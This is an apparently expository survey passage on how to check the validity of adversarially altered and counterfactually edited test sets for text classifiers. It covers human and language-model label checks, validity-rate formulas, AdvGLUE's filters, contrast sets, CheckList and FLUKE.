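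Two linguists compared the language model's edits with those of the best competing method, which was nearly always BERT-Attack or a faster variant of it. Where they had a preference, they chose the language model's version as closer in meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. Its advantage was smaller when they judged how natural the language was, and on fact-checking texts they preferred the older methods' wording in 60% of cases, partly because the language model sometimes repeated itself. These judgements are relative, so they show that the edits were usually better than BERT-Attack's, which is a low standard, but not what share of the texts still had a correct label. Classifiers built on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters were not consistently harder to fool than BERT.

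A language model's paraphrases can become much less valid when the model has to fool a classifier. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small human check on sentences from financial news, in which an ordinary paraphrasing model preserved the label in every case but seldom fooled the classifier. After the model was trained with a reward for fooling the classifier, it preserved the label in only 59% of cases, compared with 50% for the strongest competing attack. A generator's validity rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for the examples that a search selects from its output.

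The high rates in recent benchmarks mostly come from text generated without a search. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase questions from several well-known tests, sometimes changing only the vocabulary and sometimes the grammar or the whole wording. Three annotators rated the paraphrases for quality, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Romanou and colleagues mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases so that the annotators would interpret the whole scale consistently.

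Paraphrasing barely lowered most models' scores. Romanou and colleagues took the worst of the paraphrase types on each of six multiple-choice tests and averaged the losses, which came to 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and between zero and 1.2% for the six open models. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7%. Word-level damage such as typing errors lowered the same models' scores by between 6.5% and 9.4%. Newer models have since replaced these, and the task was answering questions, not classifying texts. Romanou and colleagues also warn that a language model's paraphrase may be easier to understand than the original because it tends towards standard wording, so a paraphrase can preserve the meaning perfectly and still be a weak test.

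In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) likewise found that simple changes written by a language model almost never fooled classifiers based on GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B. They also found that a language model checking for similarity could approve texts that had lost much of their content.

Some newer tools still use WordNet, but more carefully. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a library of 68 perturbations, including rewording by a language model and WordNet synonyms chosen by their sense in context, as Chiang and Lee had recommended. Another language model classified 74% of the library's word-level edits as preserving the meaning. That figure covers typing errors and dropped words as well as synonyms, and it comes from only six input texts, so it gives little idea of how much choosing the right sense helps.

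Less careful substitution still distorts results. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) altered students' answers with an automatic tool and found that synonyms harmed a language model's grading more than typing errors did. In failures it examined more closely, the substitutes had changed the answer's meaning or broken its grammar, so marking such an answer wrong may be correct.

Newer attacks are also improving on older ones. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether successful attacks had altered the original meaning, and its new method scored highest among the methods of its type. The consistency scores of an earlier method, HQA-Attack, ranged from 62% to 93% across four datasets. Because scores vary this much, a validity rate measured on one set of texts is a poor guide to the rate on another. A tester who uses a language model as a generator therefore still needs to check a sample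 of the altered texts from the benchmark itself.

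## Having people or language models check the labels

The validity rate of a set of altered texts is the share whose original label is still correct. Testers usually estimate it by asking people to label the altered texts from scratch. The design of the check matters a lot, because annotators make mistakes even on ordinary texts, and published rates for the same attack range from 41% to 93%.

### How to run a label check

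A careful check goes roughly like this:

1. Show annotators each altered text on its own, without the original text, the original label or the classifier's prediction. Someone who knows that a review used to be positive will probably read "The acting is god" as a slip for "good".
2. Have several people label each text independently.
3. Mix in unaltered texts without saying which they are. People disagree with some of the labels in any test set, and these controls measure how often.
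4. Offer "unclear" as an answer. If the only choices are "positive" and "negative", readers have to guess at a garbled review, and about half of the guesses will match the inherited label.
5. Decide beforehand how many annotators have to agree.
6. Keep the text if they agree on the inherited label, relabel it if they agree on another, and discard it if they disagree or find it unclear.

Testers should also publish how many texts they kept, relabelled and discarded. Removing bad texts repairs the benchmark, but without these counts readers can't tell how often the generator produced bad texts.

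### Asking for the label or asking about the meaning

Many studies, including the one by Morris and colleagues, show people the original and altered text side by side and ask whether the meaning is the same. This question is much stricter than asking for the label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked both questions. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers and collected altered film and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words that had each fooled a classifier.

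Their questionnaire had 378 participants. In the first part, each person saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, never two versions of the same text, and labelled each one positive or negative. In the last part, they compared four other altered texts with their originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") through 2 ("somehow") to 4 ("yes"). Participants gave 71.86% of the altered texts the label inherited from the original, but the average meaning rating was only 2.11. An attack's meaning rating is also a poor guide to how often participants' labels match the inherited ones. Two of the attacks, Kuleshov and PWWS, both averaged 2.09 for meaning, but the labels matched for 86.8% of Kuleshov's texts and 74.8% of PWWS's.

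The gap is even wider in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022), where five annotators judged only whether two texts had a similar meaning. TextFooler, with its usual sentence encoder, fooled a classifier on 96.4% of single-sentence film reviews. The success rate fell to 41.5% when only texts the annotators accepted were counted, so they had accepted about 43% of the successful attacks. On Yelp reviews the success rate fell from 90.5% to 7.2%, so they had accepted 8%. In the Dyrmishi study, by contrast, 85.9% of TextFooler's texts got the inherited label.

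The Yelp figure is probably so low because those reviews are long. An attack on a long review replaces more words, so it has more chances to change some detail. But a long review also repeats its verdict, which can make the label more likely to stay correct even when details change.

### Estimating the validity rate

Participants in the Dyrmishi study gave a different label to 28.14% of the altered texts, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the alterations changed how people understood these texts. But participants also disagreed with the labels of 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so some of the 28.14% must be disagreement that the alterations didn't cause.

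Let $m$ be the match rate, meaning the share of answers on altered texts that match the inherited label. Let $e$ be the annotators' error rate on the originals, and $v$ the validity rate. An answer can match in two ways. Either the label is still correct and the annotator reads the text correctly, or the label is now wrong and the annotator makes a mistake that happens to agree with it:

$$m=v(1-e)+(1-v)e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{m-e}{1-2e}.$$

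With $m=0.7186$ and $e=0.1122$, the validity rate is $0.6064/0.7756$, or about 78%. By this estimate, the attacks changed the correct label of about 22% of the texts, not 28%. Subtracting 11 from 28 would give 17%, which is too low because annotators' mistakes also hide some of the changed labels.

The same calculation works for each attack:

| Attack | Answers | Match with inherited label | Estimated validity rate |
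|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 233 | 55.4% | 57% |
| CLARE | 195 | 55.4% | 57% |
| PSO | 222 | 63.5% | 67% |
| BERT-Attack | 194 | 71.1% | 77% |
| PWWS | 226 | 74.8% | 82% |
| FGA | 101 | 84.2% | 94% |
| TextFooler | 192 | 85.9% | 96% |
| Kuleshov | 205 | 86.8% | 97% |
| IGA | 88 | 87.5% | 98% |
| All nine | 1,656 | 71.9% | 78% |

Of the nine match rates, only the first five differ significantly from the 88.78% for unaltered texts. BAE and CLARE, at the bottom, both take their substitutes from a masked language model, which can suggest opposites. The margin of error from sampling alone is about 3 percentage points for the overall estimate and about 9 for IGA's, so the order of the last four means little.

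The formula assumes that the task has two labels and that annotators make errors at the same rate on altered texts as on originals. The second assumption is doubtful, since participants rated the altered texts as less clear (2.60 out of 4, against 3.44 for the originals). If they misread 16% of the altered texts instead of 11%, the validity rate would be 82%.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes every text has a definite correct label. Suppose instead that the attacks never reversed a label but made some texts so unclear that readers had to guess. Then $m=v(1-e)+(1-v)/2$, which gives a validity rate of 56%, with the other 44% of texts unclear. The match rate is the same in both cases, and the questionnaire had no "unclear" option to separate them. Several answers per text would help distinguish reversed reviews from unclear ones, but the study collected 1,656 labels from a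 pool of 3,168 altered texts, so few texts can have had more than one or two readers. Unclear texts are plausible, since readers in the study by Moradi and Samwald found that about half of the texts with the riskier word-level changes no longer made sense.

Annotators' command of English made little difference to match rates, which were 72.4% for people with limited working proficiency and 70.7% for native speakers. The share of words that an attack changed did not correlate significantly with whether the label stayed the same, although changing more words did lower the ratings for meaning. Limiting the number of changed words is therefore not a substitute for checking the labels.

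### The same attacks in three studies

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on 170 IMDB reviews. They also asked 43 online workers to try to fool the same classifier by replacing single words while preserving meaning and grammar. Other people then rated the sentiment of each review from 1 to 5, with between three and four raters per text on average. A mean rating below 3 counted as negative and one above 3 as positive.

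*TCAB* reports a larger check, covering 5,581 altered texts. Five workers rated each one from 1 to 5, and a positive review counted as still positive if the median rating was above 3. This table gives the share of successful attacks whose inherited label matched the readers' verdict, without correction for annotator error:

| Study and texts | TextFooler | BAE | PSO | Faster genetic attack (FGA) |
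|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues, IMDB | 93% | 82% | 82% | 86% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, short reviews | 86% | 55% | 64% | 84% |
| *TCAB*, SST2 | 43% | 31% | 52% | 48% |
| *TCAB*, IMDB | 41% | 45% | 49% | 57% |

TextFooler's rate on IMDB reviews is 93% in one study and 41% in another. Some of the difference comes from how the studies treated undecided texts. TCAB counted a median of exactly 3 as a lost label, whereas Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an average of exactly 3. But they left out only 80 of more than 1,000 texts, too few to explain the whole 52-point gap. Sampling error can't explain it either, although TCAB's IMDB figures come from only about 45 texts per attack.

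The quality of the annotation may explain more. If five workers clicked at random on a five-point scale, their median would fall on the correct side of 3 in 32% of cases, which is not far below TCAB's rates for sentiment. The paper reports no results for unaltered texts, so we have no $e$ to put into the formula and can't tell whether TCAB's workers were careless. Mozes and colleagues did have people rate the unaltered reviews, and the average ratings correlated strongly with the true labels ($r=0.89$), so their rates seem more trustworthy for reviews of that length.

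Workers confirmed TCAB's labels much more often in abuse detection (about 81% on each of three collections of comments) than in sentiment analysis (48% to 52% on three collections). The difference is plausible, because an abusive comment often contains several insults and an attack may disguise only one. But every original in the abuse part was toxic and the workers saw only altered texts, so a worker who called everything toxic would have confirmed every label. Including some harmless comments among the controls would have revealed such workers.

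The Mozes study also shows that the texts that fool the classifier most need checking. When the workers' substitutions fooled it, only 58% of the reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 90% when the substitutions failed. The figures were 86% and 98% for the genetic attack, and 82% and 97% for BAE. This makes sense, since replacing a word with its opposite is an easy way to change a classifier's prediction. A tester who checks only a random sample of all altered texts will therefore overestimate how many of the classifier's apparent mistakes are real, so the apparent mistakes should be sampled separately.

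Reading the whole text also matters. One attack changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which looks like a reversal on its own. Readers still gave the full review an average score of 1.0, the most negative possible, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative.

### AdvGLUE and the 90% figure

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used label checks to build AdvGLUE, a benchmark based on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Of their 14 methods, five replace or misspell words, three rearrange sentences, two add distracting material such as a random web address, and four supply examples that people wrote or built from templates.

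Texts from the first two groups went through four filters:

1. Each text was designed to fool one of three models (BERT, its successor RoBERTa, or a combination of several RoBERTas). It had to fool the other two as well.
2. A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. For rearranged sentences, an automatic similarity score selected the versions closest to the original.
3. Five annotators labelled each remaining text, and at least four had to agree. These annotators had first labelled 20 ordinary examples and got at least 85% right.
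4. The label they agreed on had to be the inherited one.

Wang and colleagues write that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. This would be damning, but it doesn't follow from their data, because most of the rejected texts never reached an annotator. According to the main text, the automatic filters removed around 60% to 80% of all the examples, for poor transfer between models or too many changed words. The detailed breakdown in the appendix puts that share even higher. These are its averages over the five word-level attacks, as percentages of all the successful attacks generated:

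| Task | Didn't fool all three models | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Annotators agreed on a new label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE (the same, with two labels) | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
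| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the texts, while only 10% to 14% were removed because of the annotators' answers. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be valid, so its removal by a filter isn't evidence that its label changed. Of the texts that people read, 29% (MNLI) to 47% (SST2) were kept. Annotators agreed on a different label for 18% to 31% of the texts they read and did not agree on a label for the rest.

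Even these survival rates probably understate validity, because a four-vote rule also rejects good texts. If each annotator is right with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent, a valid text passes with probability

$$a^5+5a^4(1-a).$$

On ordinary examples, qualified annotators averaged 89.2% accuracy on SST2 and 80.4% on MNLI. At those rates, the rule would reject about 9% of unaltered film reviews and 25% of unaltered MNLI pairs. It rejected 45% of the altered MNLI pairs for lack of agreement, so perhaps half of those rejections were unrelated to the attack. This estimate is rough because real mistakes cluster on hard texts. Putting unaltered examples through the same filter would have shown how many it rejects without any attack.

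The transfer filter may have had the opposite effect, raising the share of invalid texts among those that people read. If an attack really does turn a negative review into a positive one, all three models are likely to change their predictions, so the text passes the filter. For both reasons, the survival rates don't apply to the attacks' unfiltered output.

Attacks with similar overall removal rates can also differ widely in how many of their texts pass human checks. On film reviews, Wang and colleagues removed 90.0% of the texts from TextBugger, which makes typing errors, and 90.7% of those from PSO, which replaces words. But of the texts that reached annotators, 78% of those from TextBugger were kept, compared with only 35% of those from PSO. Automatic filters accounted for most of the TextBugger removals, which fits the earlier evidence that typing errors are much less likely than word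 substitutions to change the correct label.

The finished benchmark is cleaner than the raw attacks, but it still contains errors. In one of the paper's own examples, from QQP, the first question asked whether the writer could learn mixed martial arts (MMA) at 26, the second asked the same about 24, and the pair was labeled "not equivalent". The attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?", so both now ask about the same age. The benchmark still labels the pair "not equivalent", so a model that sensibly called the questions equivalent would be marked wrong.

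Wang and colleagues did not check the labels of 1,760 of the 4,978 test items, about 35%. These are the distraction and human-written examples, which they considered valid by construction or because other people had already annotated them. That is reasonable for a random web address added to the end of a question, but relabeling a small sample would have been an easy way to catch errors.

The paper's evidence for the quality of the texts that passed its filter is partly circular. On the film reviews that passed, a randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority 87% of the time. But the filter kept only texts with at least four matching votes out of five, so this figure should be at least 80% whatever the quality of the texts. A new group of annotators would have provided an independent test.

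Wang and colleagues also threw away texts when annotators agreed on a new label, but could have corrected the labels and kept these texts in the benchmark.

### Language models as judges

Human checks are slow and expensive, so many recent studies use a language model instead. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how well this works. The study needed pairs of texts that differ in one respect but not in another, such as restaurant reviews with different opinions of the food but the same opinion of the service. Two language models, gpt-oss-120b and one from the Qwen family, judged each pair without being told which text had been edited or what the edit was meant to change. A pair passed only if both models found that the intended aspect had changed and the other had not, with no major change elsewhere and no loss of fluency.

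For restaurant reviews, Klein could compare the judges with people. The reviews came from CEBaB, a dataset in which crowd workers wrote the edits and five other workers labelled the opinions of food and service in every version. Klein used 529 pairs, including 89 in which the edit had failed according to the human majority. In 92% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human majority about whether the two texts expressed the same opinion. A single worker agreed with the majority of the other four about as often, in 90% to 91% of pairs. Qwen3-32B agreed with the human majority in only 77% to 84%, mostly because it reported changes that people didn't see.

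Despite the high agreement, the whole procedure rejected half of the correct edits, along with 84% of the failed ones. About 220 of the 440 correct edits passed, as did about 14 of the 89 failed ones, so the share of correct pairs rose from 83% before the check to 94% after it. Some of the rejected edits had lost fluency or changed the meaning in ways that the human labels didn't cover. A check of the label alone would presumably reject fewer edits.

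Losing half of the good items is tolerable if new ones are cheap to generate, provided the surviving half is not systematically easier. The 94% is harder to carry over to another benchmark, because it depends on how many items were valid to begin with. If the judges pass a share $r$ of valid items and a share $s$ of invalid ones, the validity rate after the check is

$$v'=\frac{v\,r}{v\,r+(1-v)\,s}.$$

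With $r=0.50$ and $s=0.16$, a starting rate of 83% rises to 94%. A starting rate of 50%, about what TCAB reports for sentiment, would rise to only 76%, leaving about a quarter of the accepted labels wrong. Attacks may also produce subtler errors than crowd workers do, which would raise $s$.

Klein also tested the judges by planting errors in edits that both had accepted, using 50 edits for each kind of error and dataset. When the planted error reversed the opinion in an Amazon review, both judges still accepted 6% to 8% of the pairs, mostly mixed reviews in which only one of several opinions had changed. Smaller shifts were harder for gpt-oss-120b, which on its own accepted 58% to 68% of edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker. Adding the Qwen judge lowered this to 16% to 18%. Missing a change in strength often does no harm when a task has two labels, but it matters more when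 the label is a star rating.

The judges were not fully consistent either. When Klein showed them the same edits they had accepted before, in a new order, they accepted only 86% to 94% again. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read 100 of the accepted Amazon edits. Of the edits that added or removed a negation, they considered between 12% and 22% wrong, for example because "one-of-a-kind" had become "not ordinary". The newer models agreed with each other on only 73% of the edits, so their verdicts aren't a gold standard. Still, a fair number of the edits that two judges accepted are evidently doubtful.

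Checking labels is harder when a search chooses the texts. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) looked for rewordings of a question that lead a model to give answers its source passage doesn't support. A rewording counts only if a language model judges that it and the original question imply each other. One of their methods also heavily penalizes the attacking model whenever a judge rejects a rewording. This should discourage changes of meaning, but it also rewards any rewording that the judge wrongly accepts. A search over many candidates can therefore find the judge's mistakes as well as the target model's, so the judge's error rate may be higher on the texts the search returns than on ordinary edits.

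A judge that labels texts is also a classifier, and it may share weaknesses with the classifiers under test. If an unusual synonym misleads both, the judge reports that the label has changed, and the tester discards a valid item that would have exposed the weakness. The benchmark then becomes too easy for models that resemble the judge. Klein did not use the models under study as judges, but the Qwen judges belonged to the same family as one of those models. The gpt-oss-120b judge had also written the Amazon edits, which could make it more lenient towards them.

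Language models can still do most of the reading if people check random samples of both the accepted and the rejected texts. The first sample estimates the validity rate of the finished benchmark, and the second shows how many good texts the model wrongly rejected and whether they have something in common. The samples need not be huge. If people confirm the labels of 90 out of 100 accepted texts, the validity rate is probably between 83% and 94%, before correcting for their own mistakes.

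## Building tests where the correct label should change

If AdvGLUE's builders had corrected the labels of the texts they threw away, they could have used them to test whether a classifier changes its prediction when the correct label changes. Some researchers create such texts on purpose by editing a test item just enough to change its correct label. They then label the edited version and check whether the classifier gets both versions right.

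This is nearly the reverse of an adversarial attack, which is meant to change a model's prediction without changing the correct label. The editors normally work without seeing any model's output, so that they don't target the quirks of one model.

### A worked pair

"The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" is a positive review. An editor can make it negative by changing it to "The plot is thin, and the acting is wooden". The "but" has to become "and" because the sentence no longer contains a contrast. The two versions have the same topic and length and share most of their words, so a classifier can't use any of these to tell them apart.

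| Classifier | Original (positive) | Edited (negative) | Items right | Pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the verdict on the acting | positive | negative | 2 of 2 | yes |
| Always answers "positive" | positive | positive | 1 of 2 | no |
| Answers "negative" whenever it finds "thin" | negative | negative | 1 of 2 | no |

The last two classifiers would look perfectly consistent in a test whose typing errors did not change the word "thin". In this test, they label half the items correctly but never both items in a pair, so testers score pairs as well as individual items.

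Let $a$ be accuracy on the originals, $b$ accuracy on the edited versions, and $c$ the share of pairs with both answers right. The share of pairs with exactly one right answer is then

$$a+b-2c.$$

If the task has two labels and every edit switches them, the classifier gets exactly one text in a pair right when it gives both the same answer, and only then. The accuracies on the two sets of texts, $a$ and $b$, don't determine $c$, the share of pairs in which both answers are right. It can lie anywhere between $a+b-1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of $a$ and $b$. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, the classifier can get both answers right in anywhere from 50% to 70% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

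### Reviews that crowd workers rewrote

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. They call the results counterfactually revised because each shows how the review might have read if its verdict had been the opposite. They dropped the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half of them positive. Two workers revised each review and were told to make the opposite label correct, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. The researchers read all the revisions, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one per original. This left 2,440 pairs, 488 of them for testing.

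The workers did more than swap adjectives. One changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", another put sarcastic quotation marks around "realistic", and a third raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. They seldom agreed on the smallest edit. The positions that two workers changed in the same review overlapped by 25.5% on average, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest.

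Kaushik and colleagues then trained several classifiers on 1,707 originals, on the 1,707 revised versions, or on both. Each cell gives accuracy on original test reviews, then on revised ones:

| Classifier | Trained on originals | Trained on revised reviews | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0% / 51.0% | 58.3% / 91.2% | 83.7% / 87.3% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 79.3% / 55.7% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 81.5% / 92.0% |
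| BERT | 87.4% / 82.2% | 80.4% / 90.8% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

The support vector machine, a simple method that here gives each word a weight, does no better than guessing on revised reviews if it was trained only on originals. When trained only on revised reviews, it does worse on the originals instead, so the revised reviews aren't simply harder. The likely reason is that some words are associated with a verdict without expressing it. "Romantic" is more common in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones. The workers left such words in place when they reversed the verdict, so in the revised reviews the words are associated with the opposite verdict. Training on both versions cancels the association.

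BERT scored only about five points lower on revised reviews than on the originals, and the drop was similar when it was trained on 19,000 original reviews (93.2% to 88.3%). It did much worse on a companion set of sentence pairs, where the task, as in XNLI, is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. After training on 500,000 ordinary pairs from the SNLI collection, BERT scored 90.4% on ordinary test pairs and 54.3% on pairs whose first sentence a worker had rewritten.

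That set also exposes a shortcut. An LSTM given only the second sentence, which isn't enough to do the task properly, still labeled 69.0% of ordinary pairs correctly. When workers rewrote the first sentence to change the correct label, the LSTM's accuracy fell to 15.4%, below the 34.6% it would have got by always choosing the most common label.

### Contrast sets written by experts

An ordinary test set can't reveal a shortcut that works as well on the test data as on the training data. In SNLI, for example, "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where the second sentence follows from the first. A model can use this pattern to improve its accuracy without understanding whether one sentence follows from another.

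Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who build a dataset fill such gaps themselves. They should list the abilities the dataset is meant to test, pick some test items, and edit each in ways that involve those abilities and usually change the answer. If $d$ measures how different two inputs are, a contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from

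$$\{(x',y') : d(x,x')<\varepsilon\},$$

where $y'$ is the correct label of $x'$. In practice nobody calculates $d$, and the experts judge what counts as a small edit. A model passes a set only if it gets the original and every edited version right. The share of sets it passes is its contrast consistency, which for sets with a single edit is the $c$ defined above.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. These are five of the results:

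| Task | Edited items | Sets | Score on originals | Score on edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of IMDb reviews | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is an argument for or against a claim? | 217 | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 339 | 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions needing arithmetic (DROP) | 947 | 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
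| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The sentiment edits are modest. In one review, "extremely tolerant" became "extremely amused", and "felt quite sick by the end" became "felt quite happy". BERT's consistency of 77.8% is, apart from rounding, the lowest its two accuracies allow (93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0), so it almost never got both versions of a review wrong. In about 22% of pairs, it gave both versions the same label even though the verdict had been reversed.

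The last row concerns sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, "with" belongs to "demanded". By the formula above, the parser got exactly one version right in 76% of pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser mostly had a fixed preference for one of the two words and ignored the end of the sentence.

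Consistency figures for different tasks aren't directly comparable, because larger sets are harder to pass. The yes-or-no sets contain nearly five edited questions each. If errors fell at random, a model with those accuracies would pass only about 17% of the sets. It passed 59%, so its errors are concentrated in a minority of them.

Edited items could also be harder because the editors made mistakes. To check, team members who hadn't written the edits answered at least 100 originals and their edited versions for each of four datasets. They scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so bad labels can't explain much of BERT's ten-point drop. On a set of questions about who did what in a passage, the human score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so the edited questions themselves may explain part of the model's drop.

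The experts edited the same 488 test reviews as Kaushik's workers, and the experts' versions seem to have been harder. BERT scored 84.2% on them, while the most similar BERT model scored 88.3% on the workers' versions.

### CheckList's three kinds of test

Editing by hand produces hundreds of items. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that can produce thousands from a few rules. Testers list abilities such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and try to write three kinds of test for each:

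- An **invariance test** changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the destination in a tweet to an airline, and expects the same prediction.
- A **directional test** makes a change with a predictable effect. After the tester adds "You are lame." to the tweet, for example, its sentiment score should not become more positive.
- A **minimum functionality test** is a batch of simple new sentences with known labels, usually made by filling the gaps in a template.

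Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions, so they work on unlabelled text. To ignore trivial fluctuations, Ribeiro and colleagues count a sentiment invariance test as failed only if the prediction changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. The directional tests have the same margin. These are failure rates for three commercial sentiment services, as they were in late 2019, and for two models trained on SST2:

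| Test | Kind | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name | invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Add a positive phrase | directional | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Add a negative phrase | directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
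| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | minimum functionality | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

BERT fails on 84.8% of the sentences in the last row, yet it correctly classifies 91.5% of the SST2 reviews that contain a negation. Those reviews evidently contain enough other clues that a classifier can usually label them correctly without using the "not".

A classifier that gave every tweet the same score would pass both directional tests in the table, as well as the invariance tests. It would fail only the minimum functionality tests. A directional test can be stricter if it specifies the correct label. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for classifiers that decide whether two questions are duplicates. They changed a name in one question of a duplicate pair, so that the correct label became "not duplicate". BERT failed 35.1% of these cases and RoBERTa 30.1%, although both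 had over 91% accuracy on the ordinary test.

The paper gives "negative" as the expected label for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." This is presumably a misprint, but the same mistake in a template would mislabel every sentence made from it.

CheckList helped people find bugs. The team behind Microsoft's service, which already had its own tests for negation, spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it hadn't known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people experienced with language software each had two hours to test how well BERT detected duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given CheckList's list of abilities and its templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs. Each group had only six people, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Participants also graded the severity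 of their own bugs, but a new user who graded them again gave nearly identical totals.

### Habits, cost and narrow coverage

People who write many edits tend to repeat the same types. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted the edits in Kaushik's sentence pairs by type. About 40% of the examples replaced a short phrase, while only 3% added or removed a negation. They then trained RoBERTa on edits of a single type. A model trained on insertions scored 79% on new insertions but 55% on negations. A model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs scored 69% on negations.

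Joshi and He explain this with a simple linear model, in which some features determine the label and others only correlate with it. If editors change only some of the features that determine the label, the others that determine it start to look irrelevant. Under the model's assumptions, training on such edits is worse than training without them when the edited features carry less than $(1+\sqrt{13})/6$, or about 77%, of the total signal from the features that determine the label.

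These results are about training, so they don't make an edited item unfair as a test. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that 8,300 examples from Kaushik's set were no better for training than 8,300 ordinary ones, and contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences. They still recommend such edits for testing.

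The mix of edit types affects what a test score means. If 3% of the items involve negation, a model can fail all of them and lose only three points. The best remedy is to record the type of each edit and report a separate score for each type. When Gardner and colleagues did this for 100 of their DROP items, the model scored 67.5 where the edit added a reasoning step but 47.3 where it changed the order of events.

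Another answer is to make the edits more varied. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) consider minimal edits simplistic and use a language model to make larger changes that reverse a review's sentiment. Training on the edited reviews improved sentiment classifiers, in some settings more than training on hand-written edits did. *CORE* (2022) retrieves existing text to guide its edits and also attributes much of its benefit to variety. In a test, though, larger edits make errors harder to interpret, because if a new version differs from the original in ten ways, you can't tell from a wrong answer which difference the classifier missed.

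Edits can also leave detectable traces. BERT distinguished Kaushik's revised reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, so a model trained on both might learn to treat revised reviews as a separate kind of text. Keeping the edited items out of training, as Gardner and colleagues advise, mostly avoids this.

Writing these edits takes substantial but manageable work. Kaushik's workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned 65 cents for it. Gardner's experts report one to three minutes per item for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 items, but the 588 film reviews took about 70 hours, or about seven minutes each. Each parsing item took about 15 minutes because few sentences allowed the right kind of edit. Edits that take less effort still need checking, since some of those in Klein's restaurant reviews failed.

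No number of edits can prove that a classifier is reliable. Gardner and colleagues point out that a model that fails a contrast set has a fault, but passing shows only that it handled the changes somebody thought of. This is true of every test set, although an edited one depends more on which changes its editors think of.

### FLUKE and its score for instability

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work of writing tests by having GPT-4o write the edits and people check them. The same 17 kinds of edit apply to any task, and they range from a misspelled word to a rewrite in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. Some edits should leave the correct answer unchanged and others may change it, so *FLUKE* combines noise tests with contrast sets.

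For the four classification tasks, the procedure had these steps:

1. GPT-4o edits a random test item according to a prompt for one kind of change, such as adding a negation.
2. A program discards edits that changed more characters than expected.
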